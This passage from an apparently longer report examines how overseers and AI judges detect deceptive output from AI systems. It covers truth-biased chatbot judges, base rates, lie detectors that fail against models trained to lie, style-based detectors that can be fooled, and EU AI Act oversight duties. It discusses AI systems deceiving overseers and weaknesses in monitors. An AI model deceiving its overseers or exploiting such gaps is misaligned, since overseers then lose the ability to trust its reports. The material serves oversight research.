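Software can make some of these comparisons as soon as an output appears. In the worked example, outside evidence eventually exposed 30% of deceptive outputs. If an automatic comparison with records exposed half of those immediately, the share caught at the time would rise from 4% to about 18%. The share eventually caught would still be 33%, but more than half of the discoveries would come before anyone relied on the output.

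When such a comparison finds a discrepancy, the alert should include it. People resisted bare "lie" verdicts even from a detector they knew to be 89% accurate. If an alert states that a summary reports no failed tests while the test log contains three, an overseer can check that in a minute. This recommendation is an inference from the research on evidence, since the lie-detector experiments didn't compare bare verdicts with verdicts that included a record. The alert should point to the record and not just explain its conclusion, because Danry and colleagues found that people also believe false explanations when they are well argued.

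### Handing the first pass to an AI judge

Overseers could read a larger share of the deceptive outputs if an AI judge chose what they read. Most research on AI judges tests them on statements by people, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would detect deception by other AI systems.

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that early chatbots judged 67% to 99% of statements to be true, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 59% to 64% for people. GPT-4 didn't raise the possibility of deception unless the researchers asked about it. An AI judge may therefore need a prompt about honesty as much as a person does, although software can repeat the prompt automatically for every output.

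Another model erred in the opposite direction. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reported 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, now long outdated, judged recordings of people. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends. It classified more than three-quarters of the people interviewed about cheating as liars. In one test with a realistic share of liars, its accuracy fell to 15.9%, on interviews that people judge with more than 70% accuracy.

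The base rate explains much of this. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies, the model was right about 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. By the Park–Levine formula, a judge with those rates is 53% accurate when half the speakers lie, but only 26% accurate when a tenth do. If the model again did better on lies than on truths in the test where it was 15.9% accurate, it must have accused an even larger share of honest people.

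The model may still have caught most of the lies in that test by labeling nearly everyone a liar. If overseers used such a model to choose what to read, it would miss little deception but save them almost no reading. A model that rarely labeled anyone a liar would save them a lot of reading, but most of the deception would never reach them.

Newer models did only slightly better. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judge 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews from Levine's trivia game. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were 54.6% accurate and judged 58.3% of statements true. If exactly half of the statements were lies, these averages imply a hit rate of about 46%, a false alarm rate of about 37% and a d′ of about 0.24. These are almost identical to Bond and DePaulo's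 figures for people.

The researchers also told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the judgments gave them passages from the theory's main publications. The passages made no difference to accuracy. Across the theories, accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. Models applying Levine's truth-default theory judged the most statements true. An employer who rewrites an AI judge's instructions may therefore mostly be changing how readily it labels statements deceptive, and could mistake a rise in alerts for an improvement in skill.

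None of the four models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so stronger ones may judge the same text more accurately. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) tested eight models and found that those designed to reason before answering were less trusting than the others but still more trusting than people. The 2026 task also excluded evidence and confessions, which Markowitz and Levine consider the two best ways to detect deception. An AI judge that can open the test log or the cited source has a much easier task.

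Programs trained specifically to classify statements do better than general chatbots that judge from the text alone. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 3,653 such programs and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. When 90% of statements belong to one class, the estimate is 83.6%, which is worse than the 90% a program would score by always choosing that class.

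Even so, a program with 74.4% accuracy could help overseers choose which outputs to read. If it is equally accurate on lies and truths, and 50 of 1,000 outputs are deceptive, it will flag about 37 deceptive outputs and 243 honest ones. Only 13% of its flags are correct, but an overseer who reads the 280 flagged outputs will see about 37 deceptive ones, compared with about 14 in a random sample of the same size.

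That benefit may not carry over to deceptive AI, because Loconte and colleagues left out studies of lies by language models. *Did You Lie?* (2026) tested detectors on such lies, including some that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to words. These detectors' scores, which average accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths, were typically 81% to 85% for models prompted to lie but fell to between 50% and 65% for models trained to lie. At 50%, the flagged outputs are no more likely to be deceptive than a random selection. Employers should therefore test an AI judge on the kind of deception that worries them, and their random audits should include outputs that the judge has passed.

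In an experiment published in October 2026, Pfründer and colleagues had people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite personal stories to change the verdict of a program trained to detect lies. Both had up to ten attempts at each story and saw the program's verdict after every attempt. People made true stories look deceptive in 52.2% of cases, while the model did so in 4.2%. People reduced the detail in true stories and added more words about thinking, as theories of deception would predict. The model's versions had more of the features associated with truth, whether it was supposed to make a story look true or deceptive. These results may seem to show that language models don't understand deception well enough to judge it.

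The researchers suggest that the model lacks a good representation of deceptive writing, though it might have done better with examples to follow. If they are right, the model might also be poor at recognising such writing, but that is a different task, which the experiment didn't test. The researchers used one model and one lie-detecting program, so the result could also reflect that program's quirks. The experiment also didn't test how well an AI judge can compare a claim with a record. The result does give overseers a reason to be wary of programs that judge honesty by style, because these programs may classify a language model's text as truthful whether or not it is.

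### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

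These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

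Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, because an overseer can know about the bias and still approve the fiftieth request without reading it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. A provider could still use planted cases to support the duty to watch for anomalies, and a company using the system could run drills and audits.

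For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This rule protects against false matches. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. The rule doesn't help find matches that the system missed. To catch more deception, an employer would need the opposite rule, under which one reviewer's doubt is enough to start an investigation.

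### What a detection study should report

Loconte and colleagues note that research on automated lie detection has no formal reporting standards. Only 12.46% of the reports they reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and researchers tested only 23.96% of the programs on independent data. Studies of people detecting deceptive AI have similar gaps and often leave out several figures that an employer needs for the catch-rate formula.

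A study should include a group that receives no warning and has another task. Otherwise it can measure the hit rate but not how likely people are to become suspicious unprompted. Researchers should record what these participants do, such as opening a source or refusing a request, before asking them anything about honesty. Groh and colleagues approximated this by asking some participants only what came to mind.

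Studies should also use a realistic share of deceptive messages, which requires many participants. If 2% of messages are deceptive and each participant sees 50, each will see only one deceptive message. Researchers would need about 400 participants to measure a hit rate of 10% to within three percentage points. A smaller study could use several higher base rates and report how the threshold changes between them, but it couldn't show that the trend continues down to 2%.

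Researchers should report hits and false alarms separately at every base rate, so readers can calculate d′, the threshold and the share of accusations that were correct. They should also explain how they knew a message was deceptive, and whether the system made a mistake, followed an instruction to deceive or pursued a goal of its own.

Measuring how long people take to discover a falsehood requires a follow-up. Researchers could let participants keep using the AI's answers for a month, with access to their usual sources and colleagues, and record when and how each falsehood was discovered. They should include falsehoods that nobody discovered by the end and count them as undiscovered, because averaging only the discovered ones would make detection look faster than it is. The results should give the share discovered before anyone acted on the falsehood, since an employer deciding how much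 to rely on its overseers needs that figure most.
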